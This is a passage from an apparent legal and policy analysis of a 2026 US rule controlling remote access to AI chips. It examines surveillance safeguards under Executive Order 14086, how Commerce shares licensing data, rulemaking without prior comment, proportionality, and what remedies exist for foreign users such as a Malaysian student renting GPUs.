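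Foreign companies get some protection because the order, like PPD-28, bars collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, may read a Shenzhen laboratory's messages to judge whether its AI model could help the Chinese military, but not to help an American developer copy the laboratory's training method. This matters to users of rented compute, who often upload their most valuable data and models to someone else's machines. However, the bar depends on why an agency collects the information. The order does not expressly address an agency that collects the training method for a security reason and later finds that an American company could profit from it.

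An agency must also determine that a collection activity is necessary to advance an approved intelligence priority. It must consider less intrusive sources, including diplomatic and public ones, and prefer them where they are available, feasible and appropriate. This requirement is looser than the necessity test in human rights law, because signals intelligence "does not have to be the sole means available" and an agency may intercept messages to confirm what it has learned elsewhere.

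The proportionality test requires agencies to balance the importance of the priority against the effect on everyone's privacy, regardless of nationality. The factors they may consider include how long the collection lasts, how sensitive the data is and what could happen to people who are not its targets. The student might be one of those people if an agency monitored her reseller. But the agencies do the balancing themselves, and they may overrate the importance of their own work. A Civil Liberties Protection Officer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence checks most priorities in advance. The Director can disagree with the officer's assessment, but must then show the President both views.

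For bulk data, the order keeps roughly the six purposes in PPD-28. It also requires agencies to prefer targeted collection and narrows the exception for data held temporarily. Agencies may now use such data only for the initial technical phase of a targeted operation and must then delete it. They may collect intelligence on foreign military capabilities and election interference, but may not use bulk data for either purpose. An analyst searching a bulk store for chip smugglers would therefore have to connect the search to a permitted purpose, such as countering weapons of mass destruction or cyber-attacks. That should not be difficult, since BIS gives both as reasons for the chip rules.

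The order keeps the principle of comparable retention and dissemination. It also bars agencies from passing on personal information solely because of someone's nationality or country of residence. For example, an agency could not circulate the student's name solely because she was Malaysian.

### The September 2025 review

The order encourages the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog with access to classified material, to review how agencies have written these safeguards into their policies and procedures. The board issued that review on 25 September 2025 (PCLOB, 2025). The order gave agency heads 180 days, until late March 2026, to implement or otherwise address any recommendations.

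The task was to compare each agency's written policies with the order. This is useful because analysts work from their agency's manual and may rarely look at the order itself. But analysts can ignore a policy that matches the order exactly, so a review of the text is limited evidence about whether foreigners' messages are safe.

The board was also weaker than intended. The law provides for five members, but the Trump administration removed the three Democrats in January 2025, leaving Beth Williams as the only member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported criticism from Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, after the board published a report on a different surveillance programme in April 2026. He said the board was no longer the multi-member, independent institution it was meant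 to be. His criticism also applies to the September review, when Williams was already the only member. One person can compare two documents accurately, but no other member could publish a dissent if she missed something, and the President had just shown that he was willing to remove members.

The order has remained in force under President Trump. On 20 July 2026, Williams met Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, to discuss the board's "continuing role" under the order, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

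### Why most BIS records fall outside it

Section 5(f) gives the order the same scope as PPD-28. A footnote in PPD-28 applies that directive to signals intelligence activities that collect communications or information about communications. The order defines fifteen terms, but "signals intelligence" is not among them. Agency heads can issue guidance on what the order covers, some of it classified, and the officials who hear foreigners' complaints must follow that guidance. Guidance that the public cannot see may therefore settle some doubtful cases.

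PPD-28 clearly does not cover BIS's customer records. The Commerce Department has no intelligence agency, and BIS gets the records by asking for them, as when a reseller copies a passport or an exporter files a list of remote users, without intercepting anything. *§ 4820. Enforcement*, the U.S. Code section containing the Export Control Reform Act's enforcement powers, lets the Secretary of Commerce demand or inspect the records of anyone subject to the act and issue subpoenas.

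The order opens by recognizing everyone's privacy interests, but that sentence is about what "signals intelligence activities must take into account", and all the safeguards that follow from it concern such activities. It would be reasonable to ask BIS to adopt the same principle, but the order does not require it to.

Location checks are closer to signals intelligence, because a chip sends an electronic signal when it answers a timing server. But Nvidia's version is voluntary. If the NSA secretly copied the replies from a cable to map the chips' locations, that would look much more like signals intelligence.

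Stricter rules for interception make sense because people whose emails an agency copies in secret cannot object or write more carefully, while a customer who fills in a form at least knows that someone wants the information. This reason is weaker when the customer gives her details to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur and nobody tells her that the US government now has them.

### A report filed with BIS

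Suppose the operator of a data centre in Johor wants to supply Chinese-owned companies with more compute than the November rule allows without a licence. It applies to BIS for a licence and attaches a list of its customers. The list includes the translation start-up, with its founders' names and a summary of its plans. It also includes the student, although the rule did not require this.

The act's confidentiality clause is the main protection for this information. BIS must withhold from the public anything it obtains through licence applications, reporting requirements or investigations, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. A journalist or a rival translation company could not get the list by requesting federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The clause does not distinguish between American and foreign information, so it gives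 the start-up the same protection as a company in Texas.

But the clause mainly restricts disclosure to the public, and officials can still share the list widely within the government. The chair or the senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can obtain it. Officials with information relevant to enforcement must give it to the other agencies that enforce export controls, and BIS may share it case by case with agencies that do not. The act does not condition any of this sharing on how it affects the people named. In the same section, Congress told officials to reduce the cost of reporting and record-keeping as far as effective enforcement allows, which may spare the operator some paperwork but does not protect the student's privacy.

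According to the Department of Commerce's *System of Records Notices* (2015), these files cover foreign business officials and people named in licence applications, and may contain identifying numbers, work-related data and biometrics. BIS generally keeps them for 5 to 15 years, or longer if an investigation requires it. The department can share them with the Departments of State, Justice, Defense and others for enforcement, licensing policy or "other matters of mutual interest or concern", including through shared databases. It can also send them to foreign police if the records indicate a possible breach of the law.

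Publishing such a notice is itself a safeguard, because it lets outsiders see what the department collects and why. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires these notices but gives rights only to US citizens and permanent residents. The notice describes the department's practice, but the act gives the student no right to insist that the department follow it.

The department weighs privacy against security in one part of the notice, on the public list of people who have lost their export privileges. It acknowledges that "the impact on the individual's privacy will be substantial" when it publishes details such as a date of birth, but argues that companies need these details to identify the right person and avoid mistaking someone else for them. Publishing them could therefore help the student if she shared a name with someone on the list. A proportionality test calls for this kind of reasoning, but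 the notice has no similar discussion of ordinary customers.

### An intercepted message used in chip enforcement

Now suppose the NSA is monitoring a broker who smuggles chips to a Chinese military institute. In one message, the broker tells a colleague that he will place the next order in the student's name without her knowledge, using a copy of her passport that he bought from an employee of her reseller.

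Executive Order 14086 covers the interception. The NSA must have a legitimate objective and must judge that monitoring the broker is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the consequences for bystanders. It must also comply with any American surveillance statute that applies. If the statute and the order conflict, the agency must follow the more protective rule as far as the law allows. If the agency names the student in an intelligence report, the report must meet the intelligence community's standards of accuracy and objectivity, which could matter a great deal to her because a careless summary might describe her as the buyer.

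The NSA can then tell BIS. A 2010 order by President Obama set up a centre to coordinate the enforcement of export controls, partly by serving as a "conduit" between law enforcement and the intelligence agencies. Under Executive Order 14086, the NSA would normally have to show that the student's information was of a type it could pass on about an American, and that BIS needed it and would protect it properly. But by its own terms, the order does not prevent agencies from passing on information about a crime for law enforcement purposes. Wilful breaches of export controls are crimes, so these limits are unlikely to stop the NSA from telling BIS.

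The order still covers the NSA's own copy and requires the same retention period as for comparable information about an American. The handling rules don't cover BIS's copy, because they bind "each element of the Intelligence Community" and BIS is not one. The Commerce Department's notice lists intelligence data in its files and names the Central Intelligence Agency as a source. Once the message is in those files, it is subject to the confidentiality clause, BIS's own retention periods, any conditions the NSA attached and the general rules on classified material. BIS might therefore still have the student's name long after the NSA had to delete it.

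The order forbids agencies to share personal information to get around its safeguards. For example, the NSA could not send BIS a batch of messages just to keep them past their deletion date. Sending one message to stop a real shipment is different, and most people would want the NSA to do it. The student would too, provided BIS recorded that she was a victim.

### A BIS record passed to an intelligence agency

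BIS can also share information with intelligence agencies. The NSA might ask BIS for the Johor operator's customer list to look for front companies. The NSA does not enforce export controls, so BIS can decide case by case whether to share the list. Information can reach intelligence agencies more easily by other routes. For example, the FBI investigates export crimes and also has intelligence branches, so information that BIS must share for enforcement can reach an intelligence agency without a case-by-case decision.

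The order's handling rules do not apply to the list, even after an intelligence agency receives it, because they protect "personal information collected through signals intelligence" and BIS collected this information through a licence application. The confidentiality clause should still keep the list from the public, since it protects information obtained under the act, including copies held outside BIS. But the clause sets no deletion date.

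An American on the same list would have more protection than the Malaysian student. Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs US intelligence work, requires agencies to follow approved procedures when they collect, keep or pass on information about Americans, whether or not it came from an intercepted message. PPD-28 reduced the same kind of inequality, but only for intercepted messages.

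Executive Order 14086 may even encourage agencies to use BIS records, because it directs them to prefer less intrusive sources where they can. Looking up the student in a customer list is less intrusive than reading her email, and if the list shows that she rents eight chips to work on Iban speech, the agency may lose interest in her. But the customer list also comes with fewer rules about what happens to the information afterwards.

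If the agency remains suspicious and uses her email address from the list to search for her messages, the order applies again. The agency must justify the new collection as necessary and proportionate and handle the messages under the order's rules. Those rules would still not cover the list.

### A promise without a treaty duty

PPD-28, issued in 2014, was the first broad American commitment to protect foreigners' privacy in intelligence work. It covered people in every country, including China, and set rules that officials had to follow. President Trump kept it throughout his first term, and President Biden strengthened most of its safeguards in an order that Trump has so far left in place. One reason may be that the EU relies on Biden's order in allowing companies to send personal data to the United States, so revoking it could disrupt trade. This gives people in Malaysia some indirect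 protection as well.

The case against relying on the promise is that it depends on the President. Biden withdrew most of PPD-28 in one sentence of a memorandum. He was replacing it with a stronger order, but another president could withdraw protections the same way without replacing them. The White House stated that the replacement order created no enforceable right or benefit against the United States, apart from a complaints procedure open only to people whose data comes from approved countries.

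Neither president accepted that a treaty required these safeguards. The order refers to privacy "interests" rather than rights and never mentions the ICCPR. This fits the American position that the treaty does not protect people outside US territory. Customary international law develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it, so a safeguard that a government presents as its own policy is weak evidence of a legal duty.

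A state can occasionally bind itself by a public promise alone. In the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. But the court stressed that France had intended to be bound. That intention would be hard to find in an order that disclaims almost every enforceable right and lets the President change its list of objectives in secret.

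For foreign users of American chips, though, the order's scope is a more immediate problem than whether it will last. Even if Congress wrote all its safeguards into statute, they would not cover the customer list from Johor. A president could close much of this gap the way Obama and Biden created the safeguards, by ordering BIS, and any agency that receives its records, to keep and share foreigners' information only as they would an American's. BIS would still have to share information with other enforcement agencies, because Congress requires it, but it could delete the student's details once it had established that she was a student.

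## Does anyone weigh the burden on foreign users before a rule takes effect?

Executive Order 14086 requires the NSA, before it monitors a chip smuggler, to weigh the intelligence it expects to gain against the effect on everyone's privacy, including that of foreigners. BIS has no such duty when it writes an export rule. Under American law, officials are supposed to consider the burdens of export controls, but mainly the burdens on Americans. Foreign users usually get their first chance to object after the rule has taken effect.

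### Rules first, comments later

Most US agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone and explains its final choice. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. With an interim final rule, the agency skips the proposal, binds people at once and asks for comments afterward. BIS (2022) explained this procedure in guidance on its first major chip controls and promised to respond to comments in a later final rule.

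Other agencies need a good reason to issue a rule without first taking public comment. BIS does not, because section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts its export rules from the normal procedure, as BIS has pointed out in earlier rules. The same section rules out most lawsuits over them. Congress kept two smaller checks. The Secretary of Commerce must notify two congressional committees before changing the regulations, and the public must have a chance to comment when the government identifies "emerging and foundational" technologies for new controls. Neither check gives foreign customers a say over the chips they rent.

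BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. Such speed is normal for chip controls. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) took effect three days before its official publication. BIS also skipped the proposal stage in January 2026 when it made it easier to sell the H200 to China, issuing *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) directly as a final rule.

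Officials outside BIS may have decided what to weigh in November. BIS's press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff, so BIS is collecting comments on a text that other officials drafted. The council is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a researcher who wanted to know whether anyone had discussed foreign users' privacy would have to ask the Treasury or the Commerce Department. Both can withhold their internal deliberations.

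### Whose costs officials count

In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress declared a policy of using export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for national security and foreign policy. Necessity here means restricting trade no more than American interests require. A human rights court applying its own necessity test would instead ask whether BIS could achieve its aim with less intrusion on the student. The student's privacy could matter under the act if, say, Malaysia complained and the dispute damaged relations.

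The general rules on cost-benefit analysis also don't require agencies to weigh the burden on foreign users. Since 1993, a presidential order has required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their most significant regulations. Under the White House budget office's guidance, Circular A-4, analysts focus on effects on US citizens and residents. If they choose to assess foreign effects, they report them separately. A 2023 revision gave analysts more freedom to count effects abroad, but President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version in January 2025. An analyst following the 2003 version could estimate what the Brazilian crop forecaster loses while its data centre waits for servers, but wouldn't have to.

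Agencies also estimate how many hours people will spend on new paperwork. In one earlier export rule, BIS expected no change in the hours people spent on its online licensing system. These estimates cover the time an exporter needs to enter a customer's name, but not what happens to the name afterwards. Another statute requires agencies to analyse how their rules affect small businesses, but only when the law requires them to propose the rule first, so BIS's exemption from proposing rules removes that duty too.

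BIS also focuses on American interests when it decides individual licences. The applicant is the exporter or the data centre, and the act requires officials to consider how an export would affect the US defence industrial base. An operator can explain that a local university needs the chips, and BIS can take that into account when it reviews applications case by case. But the university has no right to be heard and may never learn that the operator applied.

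American companies can advise BIS on policy through its committees of technical experts. Members need a secret-level security clearance, which in practice means they are American. The US chipmakers' trade association has asked BIS to update the committees' membership as part of working more closely with the private sector (SIA 2025). Chip sellers often have good reason to defend foreign customers, because they want to keep them. But sellers' and customers' interests diverge over personal data, since a detailed customer file costs a seller little and could protect the seller in an investigation.

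### Privacy assessments and foreigners

The US government usually looks for privacy problems in advance by preparing a privacy impact assessment. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires one before an agency sets up a computer system that handles identifiable information about the public, or starts collecting such information electronically from ten or more people. The agency must explain what it will collect and why, how it will use, share and secure the information, and what notice people will get. National security systems are exempt.

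For this purpose, the budget office's guidance defines an individual as a US citizen or permanent resident. Agencies may extend the protection to other foreigners, so BIS could include the student but doesn't have to. The Commerce Department's standard form includes a question about whether the information concerns foreign nationals, which at least prompts officials to notice them.

Even a generous assessment would examine only how BIS protects the names in its licensing system, not the rule that put them there. It would also leave out the passport copy in the reseller's files, because BIS neither collected nor holds it. By contrast, when EU law requires a company in the European Union to assess a risky use of personal data, the company must consider everyone whose data it uses, whatever their nationality. BIS could do the same without new legislation.

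### The docket open until January

BIS is accepting comments on the November rule in online docket BIS-2026-0628 until 19 January 2027, and its instructions do not limit comments to Americans. BIS asks filers to put their own names on their files, which it will publish unless the filer marks them as confidential. The student's name would therefore appear on a US government website if she filed a complaint about how widely it might be shared. The translation start-up could keep its business plans private, but it would have to cite a legal basis for confidentiality and supply a second version for publication.

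These dockets draw few comments for rules that affect a worldwide industry. The October 2023 chip rule from BIS drew 41, and the December 2024 rule drew 13. The counts do not show who commented, but a small customer who never hears of BIS is unlikely to have done so.

Host governments are better placed to speak up. The day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister was still asking Washington what it meant, especially for licences and for data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once the United States officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). American officials may have talked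 to Malaysia privately beforehand, but if so, the minister still lacked answers to some basic questions. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) carried a similar call for guidance and support for companies. BIS has since posted FAQs and instructions for exporters claiming the exemption for American-owned data centres, and it warns that the instructions may change.

Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects counting on Chinese demand may be at risk. The Malaysian government therefore has as strong a reason as anyone outside the United States to file a detailed comment, but its interest in keeping that investment differs from the student's interest in privacy.

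### Do objections change anything?

BIS sometimes acts on what companies tell it. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out further checking procedures for chip factories and packaging firms because members of the public had asked for them. Data centres could ask for similar procedures for their smallest customers.

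Other questions have gone unanswered for years. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* announced an interim rule in 2024 that revised two interim rules from 2023. The 2024 rule still gave no guidance on how to decide where a company is headquartered, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*. Data centres around the world now have to determine where their customers are headquartered.

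The biggest reversals have come as much from pressure outside the formal comment process as from comments. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was also an interim final rule, but the Biden administration gave companies until May to comply, so people could object before most of the duties applied. In April, SIA (2025) sent detailed comments calling the rule complex and impractical. US partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

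China won a different kind of reprieve by bargaining. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on certain US restricted lists. The rule took effect immediately, with 30 days for comments. It lasted about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year in return for China suspending export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). A government that controls a vital mineral can evidently get an American rule reconsidered quickly, but users of rented chips have nothing comparable to bargain with.

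Much of the pressure in Washington is for stricter controls. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised BIS for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Kessler re ECRA Loopholes* (2026) complained to the head of BIS that the agency had left another loophole open in its rules for chip factories. Members of Congress are likely to criticize officials who write a rule too loosely, but there is no obvious critic in Congress of a rule that is too strict for a foreign user, such as a student in Malaysia.

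BIS took the slower route in 2024 when it proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and it accepted comments until the end of April before anyone had to comply. The delay since then has benefited the student, because no one has had to collect her details under the scheme. Supporters of tighter controls could fairly cite the same delay as a reason to issue rules without proposing them first.

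### The case for speed and secrecy

The government's main argument for putting a rule into effect before taking comments is that advance notice helps the people it wants to stop. BIS justified the immediate effect of an earlier interim rule by citing the "national security basis" of the controls. The argument is stronger for compute, because a customer can finish training a model with a few weeks of access. During a 60-day comment period, for example, a developer with about 1,950 H100s could have matched the main training of DeepSeek's V3. An operator could also have rushed in new servers before the licence requirement began.

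But about 1,300 chips could do the same training in the 90 days that BIS gave data centres already serving Chinese companies. BIS evidently accepted that risk to avoid cutting off existing services immediately, and it also gave 30 days' grace to some shipments already on their way. Both concessions suggest that somebody considered the burden on businesses abroad. They also weaken the claim that every part of the rule was too urgent for consultation. BIS could have stopped new shipments at once and taken comments on the customer checks before requiring them.

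The rule was only a limited surprise anyway. In October 2023, BIS publicly asked for advice on controlling remote access to chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* then described the rule before it came out, citing two people familiar with the process. A Chinese company that read the news could have prepared, though it would not have known the threshold or the date. BIS also had ample time over those three years to consult users about identity checks.

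Secrecy has a better justification where intelligence is involved. If BIS explained how it had discovered a front company in Singapore, the next one would avoid the same mistakes. BIS may also need to keep some warning signs secret from smugglers. But smugglers would learn nothing useful from a time limit on keeping passport copies or a notice telling customers who will see their details. Where the evidence for a rule is secret, the government could let an official with a security clearance, independent of the drafters, assess the rule's effect on foreigners and publish a short summary. The government already accepts outside review of intelligence policy by the PCLOB, although that board is now weak, which shows that such review depends heavily on who does it.

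### Would the rule pass a proportionality test?

A human rights court would first ask what the rule is meant to achieve. Keeping large amounts of compute from companies that could help an arms-embargoed state develop weapons or carry out cyber-attacks is plainly a legitimate aim, but there are commercial and diplomatic aims too. Moolenaar expects the rule to "help protect America's lead in the AI race", and the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes growing use of export controls as a foreign policy tool. The government's willingness to trade the Affiliates Rule for minerals gives some reason to doubt how urgent it is as a security measure, though states often bargain over security and rare earths matter to American defence too. A court would probably accept the security aim, but ask for stronger reasons where a check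 served only to keep American companies ahead.

The rule also has to be capable of achieving its aim, though it need not work perfectly. Megaspeed's deals are good evidence that Chinese companies were renting chips they could not buy, so controlling large rentals should make a difference. The remaining gaps, such as renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, reduce the benefit without eliminating it. The easing of H200 sales to China in January 2026 is harder to reconcile with the aim. BIS can reply that the conditions on those sales let it control who gets the chips and how many. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States, whereas nobody was limiting rentals in Johor.

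The treatment of small customers looks weakest on necessity. BIS has limited the intrusion with a high threshold, an exemption for recommender systems and case-by-case licensing, which makes the result much narrower than the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing. But an operator still has to find the large Chinese-owned customers among all the others, and BIS has not said when it can stop looking.

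A lower limit for checks would let operators leave most small customers alone. Suppose BIS let operators accept a confirmed address and payment method from anyone renting less than two per cent of the threshold, or 240,000 TPP. That would cover up to 15 H100s, so the student renting eight would qualify. A Chinese developer hiding behind such accounts would need 51 of them to reach the threshold in one data centre. To train a single model across those accounts, the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the operator would see the traffic between supposedly unrelated customers. Watching traffic would work less well against someone who ran finished models on separate chips, so BIS might still want extra checks when many small accounts opened together.

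Agreements with host countries are another possible alternative. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, in July 2026 the agency allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced chips without a licence, under an AI agreement that also commits the Emirates to invest in American data centres. A country that can promise less investment might struggle to get the same terms, even if its security were just as good. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions and further licence requirements. These threats may persuade a government to police smuggling, but they also give local operators another reason to ask users too many questions.

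The instruction to perform "robust due diligence" also has difficulty meeting the requirement of legality, because it does not let the student predict whether a reseller will ask for her university email or her passport. The minister's questions suggest that even governments could not predict this. BIS is still issuing guidance, so it could fix the problem before the comment period closes.

### The balance for each user

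What happens to the student's answers matters more to her than the questions themselves. BIS describes no limit on how long a reseller may keep her answers or what else it may do with them, and no duty to tell her if they reach the US government. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights expected an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage of interception, including the storage and use of what an agency collects. Her passport details are less revealing than her emails, so a court might ask for less protection, but it would be unlikely to accept no protection at all.

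The start-up has more at stake, and its parent in Shenzhen gives the government more reason to be suspicious of it. At 64 H100s, the threshold leaves it free to work, which sensibly balances a real risk against a probably harmless business. But an operator may find it easier to refuse every Chinese-owned customer than to keep adding up their chips. BIS could make that less likely by confirming that operators may serve such customers below the threshold and explaining how to add up the chips. It could also promise that officials will use founders' names from licence applications only for export control and delete them after a fixed period.

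The crop forecaster has hardly any privacy complaint, since its operator needs to know little beyond who owns it, but it does face delay. Under a 1995 presidential order, agencies are supposed to decide a licence application or refer it to the President within 90 days, which is most of a soybean season. An official weighing the whole rule should count a late harvest forecast as a burden, even though a court applying the right to privacy would not count it as an interference. The official could also set a faster procedure for servers that an operator keeps apart from its Chinese customers. For now, the forecaster's best chance of getting that procedure is to hear about the docket in time and submit a comment to BIS by 19 January explaining the farming calendar.

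## What remedy has a foreign user who is wrongly refused or exposed?

A comment filed in January may improve the November rule, but it will not help anyone the rule has already harmed. A foreign user could have her compute cut off by mistake, end up on a US blacklist, or have an agency misuse her personal data. American law has procedures for all these injuries, but most are meant for other people, such as exporters, American citizens or Europeans, and hardly any lead to compensation.

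### When someone refuses compute by mistake

Suppose screening software matches the student's name with that of a researcher at a Chinese military institute, and her reseller cancels her order for the eight chips. BIS hears appeals only against its own decisions, and it has made none about her. Her best hope is to persuade the reseller that it has the wrong person. The passport copy she was reluctant to provide could help, because it shows a different date of birth from the researcher's. But she can only use it this way if the reseller tells her why it cancelled, which the November rule does not require. Malaysian courts would hear any claim she has under contract or data protection law.

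She may then have the same trouble with the next reseller, which probably uses similar software. Airline passengers who share a name with someone on a watch list have a similar problem. The US Department of Homeland Security lets them, including foreigners, apply for a number to quote when they book. BIS could issue something similar to people it has cleared. It would have to keep another file on them, and smugglers might try to borrow a cleared person's number, but an honest customer would need to prove her identity only once.

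BIS does make a decision when it refuses a licence. Suppose the operator near Campinas applies for a licence for new servers, and BIS plans to refuse because it has confused the operator with a firm that once smuggled chips. BIS must first notify the operator and explain why, as fully as national security permits, and the operator has 20 days to respond. After a final refusal, the operator has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS.

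Under the regulations, "any person directly and adversely affected" by the decision can bring this appeal. The crop forecaster could argue that this includes a customer waiting for the servers. But BIS notifies the applicant, not its customers, so the 45-day deadline could pass before the forecaster hears of the refusal. The Under Secretary can grant an informal hearing and must give written reasons. If the appeal succeeds, the operator may get its licence, but neither it nor the forecaster gets compensation for the delay.

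This appeal is quick, and the Under Secretary who decides it understands export controls. But he is reviewing his own agency, and his decision is final. He also hears appeals only about particular decisions, so nobody can use the procedure to argue that the threshold for remote access is too low or that the rule is unfair.

### Getting off the Entity List

BIS's Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals, and suppliers need a licence to provide them with controlled items. For many of those listed, BIS presumes that it will refuse the licence. Suppose BIS discovers that the Shenzhen parent sold software to the Chinese navy, and lists both the parent and the translation start-up in Singapore, which had no part in the sale. The start-up might first learn of its listing from the Federal Register. The list restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, so it does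 not clearly prohibit an operator from renting out chips that stay in its own building, but few operators would risk a violation for a customer that rents 64 chips.

The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Its members are officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee needs "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe a company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so any department can block a removal.

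The start-up can write to the committee to ask for removal. It might send its sales records, its board minutes and a promise not to deal with the parent's military customers. The committee is supposed to vote within 30 days of receiving the chair's proposal, although the members can agree to postpone. The start-up can't appeal to the Under Secretary if it loses.

Some companies do get off the list. BIS added Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used the company's products for censorship. BIS removed it that October, after Sandvine had begun to withdraw from dozens of countries. Sandvine could bargain by changing its conduct, but a company listed in error has no such conduct to change and must instead disprove facts that it may not know.

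Moloney (2025) criticises the list for its lack of transparency, long delays and limited judicial review. She wants the committee to give listed companies a factual explanation, cite the part of the statute it relies on, and publish a more realistic timetable for removals. She also wants more money and staff for the work. These proposals are modest, since the committee could still list a company quickly. The factual explanation would help the start-up most, although it would sometimes have to omit the intelligence that led to the listing. Even with only one sentence about a sale to the navy, the start-up would know which accusation to answer.

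### What an American court will consider

Companies can usually challenge a US agency's decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set it aside if it is arbitrary or lacks adequate evidence. The Export Control Reform Act excludes licence refusals and Entity List decisions from that review.

In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List for using the forced labour of Uyghurs and other minorities. The company denied this and petitioned the department without success. It then asked a court to suspend the listing, arguing that Congress had authorised the list for a set of national security purposes and had mentioned human rights in a different part of the act.

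In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the listing. Because the usual review was unavailable, Changji had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers by violating a clear and specific command in the statute. The judges found no such command, partly because the act also lets the department take other steps needed to carry it out. In a 2025 case on another subject, the US Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

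The judges ruled on the department's powers, so they did not have to decide whether there was forced labour at the mill. That makes the case little help to anyone listed by mistake. If BIS confused the start-up with another company of the same name, it would be making a factual mistake, which it could do without exceeding its powers.

The government argues that judges should be excluded because they know less than officials about security threats, and because a lawsuit might expose an informant or delay an urgent measure. But American judges already review similar lists. In January 2021, the Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies, citing evidence that included a Chinese government award to Xiaomi's founder. The exclusion did not apply to that list. In March a judge suspended the listing because the evidence was too weak, and in May the department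 agreed to drop it. Other Chinese companies have since lost cases against the department, so judges do not automatically side with the company. Congress could allow the same review of the Entity List and let judges read secret evidence in private.

### The Constitution stops near the border

The Export Control Reform Act does not expressly rule out claims under the US Constitution. Changji also made such a claim, alleging that the department had denied it a fair procedure, but did not rely on it when asking the court to suspend the listing. However, the Constitution may not protect foreign users at all.

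In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not cover a search of a foreigner's property abroad when he had no substantial voluntary connection with the United States. American drug agents had searched two houses in Mexico without a US warrant while their owner, a Mexican suspected of smuggling, was in custody in California. The Court did not count his detention as such a connection.

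Anthony Kennedy, one of the judges in the majority, stressed practical problems, such as the lack of a local judge who could issue an American warrant for a Mexican house. Under that reasoning, the student could still argue for constitutional protection, because those problems do not arise when an official in Washington opens a file. But the Court took a stricter view in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2020). American charities had already won the right to receive money for fighting AIDS without adopting a government-approved policy against prostitution, and they wanted the same freedom for their foreign affiliates. The Court refused, calling it long settled that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights. Three judges dissented, pointing out that in 2008 the Court had let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge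 their detention.

The start-up might have a stronger claim if it had an office or property in the United States. In 2001, the appeals court in Washington held that an Iranian opposition group with a presence in the country was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government designated it a terrorist organisation. On that reasoning, the start-up could demand the unclassified evidence against it, but it could still lose after responding. It could not rely on the rights of an American subsidiary, because the 2020 decision treated the charities and their foreign affiliates as legally separate.

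### When an agency misuses personal data

Suppose the student's passport details reach BIS in a licence application, and an official wrongly records her as an employee of the Chinese military institute. The Privacy Act of 1974 gives her none of the rights an American would have in her position. An American could ask to see the record, have it corrected and sue if the agency refused, and could also claim damages of at least $1,000 if the agency had intentionally or wilfully broken the act and caused a financial loss. Exemptions for law enforcement and classified records might defeat an American's claim.

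The Judicial Redress Act of 2015 extends some of these rights to citizens of countries that the Attorney General designates. Congress passed it while the United States was negotiating with the EU over police data, and the designated countries are European. They do not include any of the five countries with the new licence requirement. Even for Europeans, the act covers only records that a public body or company in a designated country sent to certain US agencies to fight crime. It probably would not cover a customer list sent to get an export licence.

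Anyone can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, so the student can ask BIS for any records that mention her and sue if it refuses. But the confidentiality clause that keeps licence applications from journalists would probably keep those records from her too, because the act treats her as a member of the public. The clause protects her privacy, but it would also stop her from finding the mistake. Congress could fix this by letting people see the entries about themselves.

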